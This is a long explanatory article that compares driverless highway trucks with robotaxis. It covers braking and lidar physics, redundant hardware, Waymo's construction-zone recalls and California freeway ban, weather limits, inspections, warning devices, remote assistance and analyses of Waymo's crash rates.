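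Swerving is limited too, because a loaded tractor-trailer can roll over at a sideways acceleration of roughly 0.35 g (about a third of the acceleration of gravity), far less than a car can tolerate. If the system keeps to a peak of 0.2 g, a smooth lane change at 65 mph takes about 3.4 seconds and 100 meters. A car that swerves at 0.5 g needs about 63 meters. A truck therefore needs less road to go around an obstacle than to stop gently, but it can go around only if the next lane is empty. A car approaching from behind 20 mph faster than the truck gains about 30 meters during the maneuver. Sensors on the sides of the cab can look back along the trailer, but the trailer blocks much of the view directly behind it.

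In a low-speed turn, the trailer's wheels cut inside the tractor's path. The planner therefore has to steer the tractor wide and track the space along the whole length of the vehicle, a problem robotaxis don't have.

### Seeing far enough

A truck that needs 155 meters to stop has to recognize an obstacle from farther away than that. Aurora mainly uses lidar for this, a sensor that measures distance with laser light. Its FirstLight lidar, a type called frequency-modulated continuous wave, sends out a continuous beam whose frequency changes and compares it with its reflection to find how far away each point is and how fast it is approaching or receding. Aurora says the version in its second-generation trucks has a range of one kilometer, double that of the closest competitor of the same type, and that this "can give the Aurora Driver more than 34 seconds to react" at highway speeds.

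A truck at 65 mph travels 29 meters per second and covers one kilometer in just over 34 seconds, so Aurora's figure is correct for an object that isn't moving. At 75 mph, it would take just under 30 seconds. To stop gently from 65 mph, the truck has to start reacting 155 meters before the object, which leaves about 29 seconds for everything else. Even this assumes that the system identifies the object as soon as the first light comes back.

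How soon the truck can recognize an object depends partly on how many lidar beams hit the object. The gap between neighboring beams is the distance times the tangent of the angle between them. For beams 0.05 degrees apart, a fine spacing for a lidar, the gap is 26 centimeters at 300 meters and 87 centimeters at one kilometer. The table uses this spacing as an illustration because the beams of Aurora's lidar may be closer together, especially in the middle of the view.

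| Object | Average lidar points at 300 m | Average lidar points at 1 km |
|---|---|---|
| Strip of tire tread, 1 m wide and 15 cm high | 2 | 0.2 |
| Standing person | 12 | 1 |
| Back of a car | 39 | 4 |
| Back of a semi-trailer | 150 | 14 |

At one kilometer, a person produces one lidar point on average. The speed measurement helps because even one point can show that something ahead is standing still while traffic is moving, but signs and bridge supports also stand still. If the system needs a dozen points to identify something, it can identify a person at about 300 meters. The truck would then be ten seconds away and would have to start a gentle stop within five. A parked car produces a dozen points at about 540 meters, which leaves 13 seconds before the truck must start braking. To get a dozen points from a person one kilometer away, the lidar would need about 11 times as many beams over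 the same part of its view.

The extra range is still useful because a system that has detected something it can't yet identify can slow down slightly while it gathers more points. Dropping from 65 to 55 mph cuts the gentle stopping distance from 155 to about 113 meters and adds a few seconds to the trip. But if most early detections turn out to be harmless, the truck will slow down often and annoy the drivers behind it.

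Hills and curves limit the benefit further. American highway engineers use the same stopping formula to decide how much road a driver must be able to see. They assume a 2.5-second delay and braking at 3.4 m/s², which gives 197 meters at 65 mph. So a truck nearing the crest of a hill may have only about 200 meters of visible road ahead, however good its lidar. That is still enough for a gentle stop if the system reacts within half a second, and a roof-mounted sensor on a truck has a longer view over the crest than a driver in a car.

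Aurora also calls the lidar's performance "superhuman", which is most plausible at night. Normal human eyesight can separate details about 0.017 degrees apart, or 29 centimeters at one kilometer, which is finer than the beams in the example. In daylight, a trucker can notice a stopped vehicle from far away. In the dark, low-beam headlights reach only a fraction of the distance the lidar covers with its own light.

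Lockridge (2026), in *Tesla Wants a Self-Driving Semi. Are Cameras Enough?*, asked whether Tesla's camera-only system could work on an 80,000-pound truck. Cameras have fine resolution. One that spreads 3,840 pixels across a 30-degree view has a pixel every 14 centimeters at one kilometer. Measuring distance is harder. Two such cameras mounted a meter apart can estimate distance by comparing their images, but an error of a quarter of a pixel becomes 3 meters at a range of 300 meters and 35 meters at a kilometer. The system also has to calculate speeds from these uncertain distances. Tesla's robotaxis don't show whether cameras are enough for a truck, because a car on a city street rarely needs to measure anything that far away.

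Much of the public research on object detection has focused on city driving. The widely used nuScenes benchmark scores vehicle detection only out to 50 meters, and the main lidar data in the Waymo Open Dataset stop at 75 meters. A truck at 65 mph covers 75 meters in 2.6 seconds and needs twice that distance for a gentle stop. Many of the methods from this research are hard to extend to longer ranges because they divide the surroundings into a flat grid of equal cells, and going from 75 to 300 meters multiplies the number of cells by 16. Most of the added cells are empty, so researchers have developed methods that compute only where there are lidar points. But each distant object has few points, so these methods have less data at the long ranges where a truck needs them.

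Cab movement makes a truck's sensors less reliable at long range. The cab rides on its own suspension, so sensors mounted on it shake, and they tilt forward when the truck brakes. An error of 0.1 degrees in a sensor's direction shifts an object's apparent position sideways by half a meter at 300 meters, and by 1.75 meters at one kilometer. A highway lane is about 3.7 meters wide, so at the longer distance the error could make a car parked on the shoulder appear to be in the truck's lane. If the cab pitches forward by one degree, a beam aimed 300 meters ahead will land more than 5 meters too low, or hit the road first. The system has to measure these movements continuously and correct for them. A robotaxi shakes too, but an error of 0.1 degrees shifts the apparent position of an object 50 meters away by only 9 centimeters.

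### Where a vehicle can stop when something breaks

When a robotaxi has a serious fault at 25 mph, it can often just brake. A hard stop takes about two seconds and 13 meters, and drivers behind it are usually going slowly enough to stop or steer around it. Even if the steering has failed, the car will probably stay in its lane. With 65 centimeters to spare on each side and a heading one degree off straight, the car would need more than three seconds to cross the line.

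A truck at 65 mph has much less time. It is about 2.6 meters wide, so in a 3.7-meter lane it has roughly half a meter on each side. If it points one degree off straight, it leaves the lane in about one second. A gentle stop takes ten seconds, so the steering has to keep working throughout. Even a straight stop would leave a long trailer in a lane where other vehicles arrive at highway speed. Paxton notes that a disabled truck can block several lanes or other drivers' line of sight, but thinks a damaged robotaxi needs no special handling on a highway. That seems to understate the robotaxi's risk, since any car stopped in a fast lane is dangerous, though a car fits much more easily than a truck on a narrow shoulder.

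So the truck needs a planned fallback maneuver. The system has to keep track of where it could leave traffic, and it can't assume there is always a suitable shoulder. Shoulders are often narrow on bridges, and roadworks can remove them. If the next suitable place to stop is a mile away, the truck has to keep driving for about 55 seconds after the fault. Its steering, brakes, electrical power, computers and enough of its sensors have to keep working for all of that time.

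In an ordinary vehicle, the driver is part of the backup for the brakes. In one eCFR test, a car with its power brake assistance disabled must still stop from 100 km/h within 168 meters, and the driver may press the pedal with up to 500 newtons of force (about 112 pounds). A driverless car has nobody to press harder, so it needs a second powered way to apply the brakes.

Truck brakes already have some protection against failure. Springs apply the brakes if the air pressure falls too low, which prevents a runaway but may stop the truck in its lane. Federal rules also require some braking to remain after a single failure in the system that holds the air. This requirement is modest, since an unloaded tractor with no trailer is allowed 720 feet to stop from 60 mph. When NHTSA cut the limit for normal stopping distance by 30 percent, it did not change the limit for failed brakes. Trucking companies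 and manufacturers had argued that a brake failure would very rarely coincide with an imminent crash, and the agency accepted that stronger emergency braking could make tractors less stable.

Developers have responded by duplicating the systems for which a driver would otherwise be the backup. Waabi's truck has backup power distribution, computing, steering and braking, according to Mobility Engineering. *Aurora Rolls Out Next Generation of Driverless Trucks for Commercial Freight* (Lockridge, 2026) reports that Roush is installing redundant systems on the International tractors for Aurora. In a duplicated steering system, either of two motors can turn the wheels, and each has its own controller and power supply. If one motor fails, the other keeps the truck in its lane until the truck reaches a safe place.

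How much this helps depends on whether the two halves can fail together. Suppose each steering unit fails once in 100,000 hours of driving, and the truck needs one minute to pull over. If the failures are independent, the chance that the second unit fails during that minute is about one in six million, so a double failure would almost never happen. But suppose one failure in a hundred has a shared cause, such as a software fault or water in a connector, and disables both units. The truck would then lose all steering about once in ten million hours. A fleet of 200 trucks, each driving 4,000 miles a week, would have such a failure about once in 14 years, while a fleet of 10,000 would have three or four a year. These figures are invented, but they show why a developer has to look for shared causes as well as add spare parts. It also has to check the spare before each trip, in case it has failed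 unnoticed.

Robotaxis also carry backup brakes and steering, but choosing a safe fallback in a city is not always simple. In the October 2023 accident that led Cruise to take its cars off the road, another vehicle knocked a woman into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over with her underneath and dragged her about 20 feet. Pulling over is usually better than blocking a lane, but here the car should have stayed where it was. It had the brakes and steering it needed, but its system had misclassified the collision. A city car can stop where it is more often than a highway truck can, but its system still has to recognize when it should.

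### How much of the claim survives

Highways do involve simpler interactions than city streets. A driving system on an interstate has fewer kinds of road user to deal with and fewer moves to predict, and its plans rarely depend on inferring a pedestrian's intentions. Repetition also helps, at least on a small network. Aurora prepared its Dallas to Laredo route in six weeks, which is consistent with this, although the company already had years of experience on other highways.

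The whole system isn't necessarily easier to build, because on a highway the part that interprets other people's behavior has less to do, but the sensors, brakes and steering must meet higher demands. A developer can improve its software on its own, but it needs a truck manufacturer or a contractor to supply and test duplicated hardware. The base truck has already held Aurora back once, when PACCAR asked for an observer because of prototype parts. Otto's plan to fit a $30,000 kit to an existing truck left out most of this hardware and testing, which made sense only because a driver would still be aboard.

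The assumption that trucks can stay on the highway is also weakening. Lior Ron, the Otto founder who called highways "simpler by nature" in 2016, now works at Waabi, which designs its system for surface streets as well. In Transport Topics' *Autonomous Truck Developers Set Stage for Large-Scale Deployment*, Ron said hub-to-hub operation has a place but called it "crutches for autonomy", because customers want freight delivered to their own sites. Urmson made the same argument for direct delivery in January 2026.

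Aurora's trucks already drive 7 miles of surface streets to and from the highway in Houston. Those miles are only about 3 percent of the distance from Dallas, but they include the kinds of junction that highway driving was supposed to avoid. In spring 2026, the company was also running supervised tests of its trucks at weigh stations and truck-stop fuel pumps. It expected most of its revenue for the year to come from trips between customers' facilities.

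## Roadworks, weather, breakdowns and freight yards

Forecasters who expected trucks to come first mostly pictured an open highway in good weather. Highways also have roadworks, fog and breakdowns, and truck drivers do a lot of work besides driving. A developer that removes the driver has to give each of those jobs to a machine or another person.

### Roadworks at highway speed

Driving systems usually rely on a stored map of where each lane runs. Roadworks can make that map wrong within minutes. Cones may close a lane that the map shows as open, or send traffic across a painted line and onto the shoulder. The system then has to give its sensors priority over its map while driving at full speed a few feet from workers.

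American guidelines for temporary traffic control allow sparse markings. On a 65 mph road, a slanting line of cones about 780 feet long moves traffic out of a 12-foot lane. Beyond it, the cones along the closed lane can stand 130 feet apart, far enough for a car to pass between them. People see the row as a barrier, but a driving system has to infer the barrier from small objects that it passes every 1.4 seconds.

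Each cone is also hard to detect from far away. With lidar beams 0.05 degrees apart, a 28-inch cone produces about two points at 300 meters and doesn't produce a dozen until about 125 meters. By then a truck is just over four seconds away and can no longer stop gently. Cameras help because cones are bright orange, and crews put warning signs well ahead of the first cone, though the system has to interpret those signs correctly too.

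### Waymo's two freeway pauses

In April 2026, five months after Waymo opened freeway rides to the public, its cars drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones in Phoenix. This happened once on April 11 and five times on April 19, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo filed. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how it handled known closures. On May 18, seven Waymo cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction.

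Waymo gave two causes. The system sometimes failed to recognize the construction zone, and sometimes put too much weight on avoiding other freeway hazards. The second cause is harder to fix with better sensors, because a car trying to keep clear of a truck may move into a lane that is empty only because a crew has closed it. Barmann (2026), in *Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall*, quoted a passenger whose car had "blasted through cones, swerved huge trucks and sped away from the cops".

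SFist (2026) reported on May 22 that Waymo had taken its cars off freeways in the Bay Area, Los Angeles, Phoenix and Miami. In June, Waymo decided to recall 3,871 cars, which meant updating their software, since Waymo owns them all. The new version was better at recognizing construction zones, gave them priority over other freeway hazards and slowed the car when it might be in one. Waymo also gave its remote staff more ways to help a car that had entered a construction zone.

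Waymo told the regulator that it began resuming freeway driving on June 25, but news reports put the return in late July. The earlier date may refer to driving without passengers.

The update did not solve the problem. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reported that Waymo's cars had eight more closed-lane incidents between October 1 and November 6. *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter) gives the dates of the two incidents that California's regulator singled out. On November 5, three cars entered an active closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, a Waymo on Interstate 280 came up behind highway patrol cars running a traffic break, in which officers drive slowly across the lanes to hold traffic back. The Waymo moved onto the shoulder to get past, and an officer swerved in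 front of it to slow it down.

On November 6, Waymo updated its software so that its cars would encounter fewer closed lanes. Three days later, three more cars entered lanes that a crew had closed with cones (Wilkins, 2026, *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*).

On November 11, the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues the state's permits for driverless vehicles, barred Waymo from operating or testing driverless cars on any freeway in the state. The department found that these operations "pose an imminent hazard to public safety due to recurring incursions" into active construction zones (*DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA*, 2026). A DMV spokesperson told KQED that the incidents came after earlier restrictions and corrective actions (*‘Hazard to Public Safety’*).

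Before freeway service can resume in California, Waymo must give the DMV evidence that its cars can safely detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other situations within their operating domain. The department will review the corrections and keep the restriction if it finds remaining deficiencies or if new information shows that the hazard persists. The DMV has not said how many test miles would be enough or set a date.

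The order covered only California, but Waymo stopped driverless freeway rides everywhere. It had offered them in five of its 13 areas by its own count, according to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026). *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports that the company still tests on freeways with specialists behind the wheel.

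On November 19, Waymo filed two recalls, each of which appears to cover its whole fleet of 4,488 cars. One concerns closed freeway lanes. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that the company is still working on a remedy for that problem and is keeping its cars off freeways for now. The other recall concerns intersections where a person directs traffic. It followed a collision involving a Waymo that was obeying an officer's directions when something briefly blocked the officer from view. Waymo had finished the update for this second recall by November 6.

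Waymo says none of the closed-lane incidents caused a collision or an injury. Calculating their rate would require the number of freeway miles, and a few dozen mistakes might be a small share of all the roadworks the cars passed. But the mistakes continued after three rounds of corrections in seven months. Roadworks vary so much that a system can handle one layout correctly and fail at the next.

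The ban left most of Waymo's business intact because its cars could still take surface streets. A similar order in Texas would stop nearly all of Aurora's driverless freight. But Aurora runs a few fixed routes, so it can check each of them for planned closures before a truck leaves. Those checks don't help when police close a lane after a crash while the truck is on its way.

### Rain, fog, wind and ice

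Aurora said that bad weather limited its driverless running in Texas about 40 percent of the time in 2025. The service had begun in daylight and good weather, and Aurora added night driving that summer. Early in 2026, it validated a software release for rain, fog and heavy wind, which had accounted for most of that time, but not for snow or ice. The trucks presumably still can't run in the most severe rain and wind, which often stop human drivers too.

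In fog, a driverless truck has to slow down until it can stop within the distance its sensors cover. If that distance is 100 meters, a truck that brakes gently can go about 50 mph. At 50 meters, it can go only about 35 mph, which is dangerous if the drivers behind are going faster. Rain scatters lidar light and leaves drops on the sensor covers, and the spray from another truck can hide a car completely. Radar gets through rain and spray fairly well but gives a coarser picture.

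Wind mostly affects the trailer. A 50 mph crosswind pushes on the side of a 53-foot trailer with a force of roughly 3,000 pounds, and an empty trailer has little weight to resist it. Ice is worse than any of these because it reduces the grip needed for both steering and braking. If ice allows a deceleration of only 1 m/s², a truck at 65 mph needs about 435 meters to stop. Aurora's routes across the Southwest seldom freeze, but Dallas has ice storms, and ice would close much of the northern United States to driverless trucks for part of every winter.

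Bad weather is harder to avoid on long trips. Suppose each hour of driving carries a 2 percent chance of weather the system can't handle. A 15-minute taxi ride would have about a 0.5 percent chance of running into it, a four-hour run from Dallas to Houston about 8 percent, and a 15-hour run from Fort Worth to Phoenix about 26 percent. Forecasts reduce the risk for every trip, but they are least reliable for the last hours of the longest ones. A truck that has to stop halfway also needs somewhere legal to park, and truck parking is scarce on many American highways.

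Robotaxis have weather limits too. In May 2026, Waymo suspended all service in Atlanta, San Antonio, Houston and Dallas because of extreme weather, after some of its cars drove into flooded areas. It had already issued a recall over flooding. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), a Waymo on a faster road might detect a flooded lane it couldn't cross and slow down but not stop. NHTSA records that Waymo tightened its weather limits and updated its maps as an interim remedy.

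During such a pause, a rider can call a car with a human driver. A trucking company can switch to human drivers only if it keeps them available, and bad weather may stop every driverless truck in a region at once. Whenever the system can't work, the carrier has idle trucks and must find drivers at short notice. Aurora's validation for rain and fog probably matters as much to its customers as any of its new routes.

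### The driver's other jobs

A truck driver checks the brakes, tires, lights and couplings before setting out, and federal rules forbid the driver to leave until satisfied that they work. For driverless trucks, the Commercial Vehicle Safety Alliance, an association of the officials who inspect trucks across North America, has designed a stricter inspection. Specially trained technicians carry it out before departure and at set intervals on longer trips, and the truck can't leave until they fix any defects they find.

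**Roadside police checks.** In return for that inspection, the alliance's plan lets a driverless truck skip routine roadside checks. The truck reports electronically that it has passed its inspection and that its driving system is working. Officers can still stop it if they notice an obvious danger. The system then has to recognize the patrol car's lights and pull over, and the officer talks to the developer's staff by phone. Some ordinary checks are hard to do without a driver because the inspector often needs someone in the cab to press the brake pedal or turn on the lights.

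**Weigh stations.** Many trucks with drivers already skip weigh stations by using services that identify the truck as it approaches and look up the carrier's safety record. Driverless trucks can use these services too, provided someone has weighed the load at the terminal. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) announced rules that opened the state's roads to heavy driverless vehicles, but Insurance Journal (2026) reported that those trucks must still stop at patrol stations. To do that, a truck must pull into the correct lane, stop in the right place and perhaps follow an officer's hand signals. A Waymo has already failed to follow hand signals safely at an intersection. Aurora was practicing weigh station stops with people aboard in spring 2026.

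**Fuel.** Terminal staff can fill the tanks between trips. At 6.5 miles per gallon, a round trip between Dallas and Houston takes about 75 gallons, well within what a long-haul tractor carries. The 1,000 miles from Fort Worth to Phoenix take about 155 gallons, which is possible with large tanks but leaves less in reserve. A truck that goes straight from one customer to another may not visit a terminal, so Aurora has also been testing stops at truck-stop pumps, where someone would still have to pump the fuel.

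Tire pressure sensors can detect a slow leak, and many trailers can top up their tires from the truck's air supply. Drivers also notice problems such as a new vibration or the smell of an overheated brake, which developers have to add sensors to detect. A driverless truck would have to wait for a repair service to change a tire, as most truckers already do.

**Load security.** Federal rules require the driver to check the cargo's fastenings within the first 50 miles, and after that at least every three hours or 150 miles. On a 240-mile run, the driver must stop at least twice. The rule exempts a sealed trailer that the driver has orders not to open, so only the people who load it check the cargo. Driverless trucks therefore suit sealed trailers much better than open flatbeds, where a strap can work loose on the road.

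**Docking in a customer's yard.** Someone has to back the trailer up to a loading dock, lower its legs and disconnect the air and power lines. Reversing a trailer is unstable, since any angle between it and the tractor grows unless the driver keeps correcting it, and the yard is full of people on foot and other trucks. Local drivers do this in hub-to-hub operation. When a driverless truck goes directly to a customer, it can leave the trailer in an open area for the customer's yard driver to take to the dock. Most yards still use human drivers, but Outrider, a Colorado company, makes driverless yard tractors with a robotic arm that connects the trailer's brake line.

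None of these jobs requires a breakthrough in AI, and all but the last usually take a few minutes. But a long-haul driver does them wherever the truck is, while the replacements are mostly people who work at fixed sites. This favors routes between two staffed terminals, an arrangement developers now want to stop using.

### The dispute over warning triangles

A truck with nobody aboard can't put out the warning devices that federal rules require when a truck stops on a highway or its shoulder, and this has led to a lawsuit. The rules give the driver ten minutes to place three devices, usually reflective triangles. On a divided highway, they go about 10, 100 and 200 feet behind the truck. If a hill or a curve hides the truck, one of them must be 100 to 500 feet away, where approaching drivers can see it in time.

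In early 2023, Aurora and Waymo, which was still developing trucks, asked the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration for a five-year exemption so they could use flashing beacons on the cab instead of warning triangles on the road. The case for beacons is fairly good on a straight road. They start flashing as soon as the truck stops, they are visible from far away at night, and nobody has to walk along the highway to set them up. A driver doing 65 mph would reach a triangle 200 feet behind the truck only about two seconds before reaching the truck itself. But a beacon on the cab can't be placed around a bend to warn drivers who can't yet see the truck, and it stops working if the truck loses all power.

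The agency refused the exemption in December 2024 because it was not convinced that beacons would be as safe as triangles, and because the exemption would cover too many operators with too little monitoring. Aurora challenged the refusal in a federal appeals court in January 2025 and launched its service that spring without the exemption. For most of the following year, the observer in the cab could presumably have put out the triangles.

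In October 2025, the agency changed course and gave Aurora a waiver to use the beacons. By law, such a waiver can last at most three months, and an exemption at most five years. The AMERICA DRIVES Act, a bill introduced in the House of Representatives in July 2025, proposed to allow beacons by statute. Unless Congress or the agency changes the rule, a developer that wants to run trucks with no one aboard needs either a series of temporary permissions or a person close enough to reach the truck within ten minutes.

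### Help for a stranded car and a stranded truck

Driverless vehicles get remote help before anyone comes in person. When a Waymo can't tell how to proceed, it sends a question to a remote assistant, who looks through the car's cameras and answers the question or suggests a path. The car still does the driving. Aurora's remote staff work much the same way. The California DMV's draft rules (2025) distinguish such assistants from remote drivers and include training requirements for both. Bryan Reimer, a researcher at MIT who studies automated vehicles, told Sataua that "there is a lot of human components behind the scenes".

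Remote advice works best when the vehicle can wait for it. If an assistant takes ten seconds to understand a scene and reply, a car at 25 mph would travel 110 meters in that time, but it can usually stop and wait. A truck at 65 mph would travel 290 meters and may already be past the cones when the reply arrives. So on a highway the system has to make the urgent decision alone, and the assistant is mostly useful once the truck has slowed or stopped.

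California's new rules require companies to answer calls from emergency officials within 30 seconds. California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited* reports that officials can also electronically order a fleet to leave or avoid an area, and the company then has two minutes to direct its vehicles accordingly. A robotaxi can turn at the next corner, but a truck on a highway has to continue to the next exit. At 65 mph, it covers more than two miles in those two minutes.

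Remote help for robotaxis is limited by the number of staff. Waymo said in early 2026 that about 70 remote assistants were on duty at any time for a fleet of about 3,000 cars, which is enough only if few cars need help at once. During a large power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, many traffic lights went dark, and Waymo's cars sent so many requests for confirmation at intersections that replies slowed down. Some cars blocked the road, and the company suspended service.

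When a robotaxi needs help in person, someone is usually nearby. At 20 mph, a technician five miles away can arrive in about 15 minutes, and the passenger can take another car in the meantime. An ordinary tow truck can remove the vehicle. The job may not require a technician. Waymo's cars can't drive off with a door open, and in Atlanta the company has tried paying DoorDash delivery drivers to close doors that passengers left ajar.

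A truck 100 miles from a depot has to wait about an hour and a half for a van from that depot, assuming the van leaves immediately. A local repair service may get there sooner to fix a flat tire or a burst hose, as it would for any trucker, but it probably can't repair a lidar or a backup steering motor. If the driving system itself has failed, the developer has to send someone with a commercial license to drive the truck away, or a heavy tow truck and a second tractor for the load. Nobody is in the cab to tell the mechanic what happened or to tighten a loose fitting.

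The difference shrinks as traffic on a route grows. To reach any breakdown within an hour at 65 mph, a developer needs a base every 130 miles. Besides the terminals at each end, that means one base between Dallas and Houston and four between Fort Worth and El Paso, which are about 600 miles apart. The number of bases is the same for five trucks as for 500. If trucks need roadside help once every 30,000 miles, a plausible figure I made up for illustration, Aurora's 9,000 miles a week would produce about one call every three weeks. Its planned 200 trucks would produce about 27 a week, enough to keep crews at some bases busy. Until then, it may be cheaper to send help with the truck, which would explain why a roadside specialist sometimes rides in the back of Aurora's new trucks on longer routes.

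## What the crash records can show

Waymo has driven enough miles to show that its cars are in fewer injury crashes than human drivers on the same city streets. No developer of driverless highway trucks has the mileage to show anything similar. Aurora's trucks have a clean record by the company's own measure, but an average human driver would have a fair chance of matching it over so few miles. Truck developers therefore have to argue for safety mostly from engineering and tests.

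### Comparing a fleet with human drivers

A crash rate is the number of crashes divided by the miles driven, so comparing a driverless fleet with human drivers requires both numbers for each. A standing NHTSA order from 2021 requires developers to report their crashes but not their mileage. Waymo publishes its driverless miles voluntarily. Other robotaxi companies don't, so their crash rates can't be calculated, according to *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research group funded by insurers. Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* (2026) likewise says that inconsistent reporting leaves no common standard for judging safety claims.

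Developers also report minor crashes that human drivers often don't. Until June 2025, they had to report contact that caused any property damage. In 41 percent of Waymo's reported collisions, the impact changed each vehicle's speed by less than 1 mph. People rarely call the police about a scratch, and IIHS says that around half of all crashes involving human drivers and a third of injury crashes go unreported.

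NHTSA has since let companies leave out most crashes with no injury and less than $1,000 of damage. They must still report such a crash if it involved only one vehicle or if their vehicle hit something. Waymo (2025) stopped comparing minor crashes with those of human drivers because no data on human drivers follow that rule. Injuries and deployed airbags are more reliable measures because companies must report all of them and people report them more often than scratches.

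Another common mistake is to confuse crashes with crashed vehicles. If two people each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, there has been one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has had one crash in 100 miles. A fleet's crash rate is like the individual driver's, because it counts every crash that involved one of the fleet's vehicles. In 2022, the United States had 1.9 police-reported crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. An analyst who compares a fleet's rate with the lower number will make the fleet look about 1.7 times as dangerous as it is.

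The comparison between robotaxis and human drivers also has to account for where they drive. Robotaxis drive mostly in the dense parts of a city, because that is where riders want to go, and people crash more there. Waymo therefore divides each city into areas of about half a square mile and weights the human crash rate by how much its own cars drive in each. This adjustment is reasonable, but it raised the human rates by 18 to 29 percent when Waymo introduced it in 2024, which made Waymo look better by comparison.

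### Waymo's 271 million miles

Waymo's latest analysis covers 271.3 million driverless miles through June 2026 in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. It includes every crash in which something touched a Waymo that was not parked, regardless of fault. The human benchmark comes from police reports about passenger vehicles on surface streets in the same areas. Waymo assumes that 32 percent of injury crashes are never reported to the police and raises the human injury-crash rate accordingly, but it doesn't adjust the human rates for other outcomes.

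| Outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in the Waymo | 0.05 | 1.06 | −95% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

These rates imply about 183 injury crashes, where human drivers would have had about 1,024. The count is large enough that chance has little effect on the result. The 95 percent interval is about 157 to 212 crashes, or a reduction of 79 to 85 percent if the human benchmark is exact. The result for serious injuries rests on only three crashes, against an expected 58, so the interval for that reduction is wider, at about 85 to 99 percent.

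The benchmark is less certain than the count because it is corrected for unreported injuries using a national estimate, which Waymo acknowledges may not fit every city. Without that correction, the reduction in injury crashes would still be about 74 percent. The reduction in airbag crashes, which involves no such correction, is also 82 percent.

For trucks, the breakdown by type of crash is more useful than the total. Of the 841 injury crashes that Waymo says its cars avoided, 389 were collisions between vehicles at intersections, a type of crash it reduced by 96 percent. A truck on an interstate could gain very little from that reduction. Rear-end crashes matter more on a highway, and Waymo reduced those by only 48 percent, to 88 from an expected 169.

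That figure combines crashes in which Waymo's cars hit another vehicle with crashes in which they were hit. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), the full IIHS study, separates the two. Waymo's cars rear-ended other vehicles 91 percent less often than human drivers did, while other drivers rear-ended them 40 percent less often. The 91 percent reduction is encouraging for trucks, since a heavy truck does the most harm when it runs into something. But it comes mostly from driving at city speeds, where a car needs to see only a fraction as far ahead as a truck does on the highway.

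### Objections and outside studies

Waymo leaves freeways out of its benchmark because it has driven too few miles on them for a separate comparison, and its analysis doesn't report how many of the 271.3 million miles were on freeways. If some were, the comparison would make Waymo look slightly safer than it is, because people crash less on freeways. If a tenth of the miles were on freeways and the human injury rate there were half the rate on other roads, the reduction would fall from 82 to 81 percent. More importantly, the analysis provides almost no evidence of how safely a driverless car handles a freeway. It excludes even Waymo's closed-lane incidents, because they weren't crashes.

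Waymo's main analysis can't match driving by the hour because the traffic data are annual averages, and this probably biases the result against Waymo. A separate study (Waymo, 2026; results reprinted in Awan, 2026, *Waymo research*) compared Waymo's cars with people driving in the same places at the same times. Human crash rates are several times higher than average between midnight and 4 a.m., and Waymo drives about four times as large a share of its miles overnight as people do. Over 127 million miles, its cars were in 359 fewer injury crashes than the matched human drivers would have been. A little over half of the avoided crashes were between 8 p.m. and 4 a.m.

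The average human driver is also a low standard, since the average includes drunk and exhausted drivers and people in old cars. Insurance claims allow a slightly stricter test. The reinsurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, studied liability claims over 25.3 million driverless miles. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that property-damage claims were 88 percent lower than for all human drivers, and bodily-injury claims were 92 percent lower. Compared with people driving recent models with modern safety features, the reductions were 86 and 90 percent, so newer cars explain very little of the gap. Claims also reflect who had to pay, which Waymo's crash counts do not. There is no equally good comparison with sober, attentive drivers, because nobody records how many miles they drive.

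IIHS did the most independent study. Its researchers took the federal reports for 2021 to 2024, removed duplicates and incidents that weren't real crashes on public roads, and read the remaining 736 to judge which ones a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Only 22 percent qualified. Waymo's cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless miles, or 1.28 per million, which is 68 percent lower than the rate of 4.06 for human drivers (Smart Cities Dive gives both rates). Their injury crash rate was 81 percent lower, almost the same as Waymo's own figure.

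Waymo's crash rate was 76 percent lower than the human rate in Phoenix but only 35 percent lower in San Francisco, and it was 4 percent higher in Austin, where Waymo had driven little. The San Francisco gap may look smaller partly because California police records leave out many crashes without injuries, which lowers the human rate. The overall estimate is also cautious because IIHS counted every Waymo crash that should have been reported but only the human crashes that actually were. The study isn't entirely independent of Waymo, which supplied the mileage, and two of the study's three authors had earlier written a checklist for such studies with Waymo researchers.

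Robotaxis often crash with no passengers aboard, which lowers the share of their crashes that injure someone. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, analyzed federal reports from all the robotaxi operators and found that 52 percent of driverless crashes involved a car with no passengers. Among the more severe crashes, 28 percent of the driverless ones caused an injury, compared with 66 percent of the human-driven ones. When Jang counted only driverless cars with someone inside, the share rose to 44 percent. Empty cars therefore explained about 42 percent of the gap in injuries per crash, but this comparison doesn't measure how often cars crash. Waymo points out that its airbags deploy even in empty cars, and that the airbag rates fell just as much as the injury rates.

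Bryan Reimer of MIT raised a different objection, telling Sataua that Waymo's software and vehicles keep changing, so many of the miles were driven by a system that no longer exists. Waymo pools miles across versions because smaller groups would give less certain results. Pooling would understate the current system's safety if every version were better than the last, but it could also hide a bad update for months.

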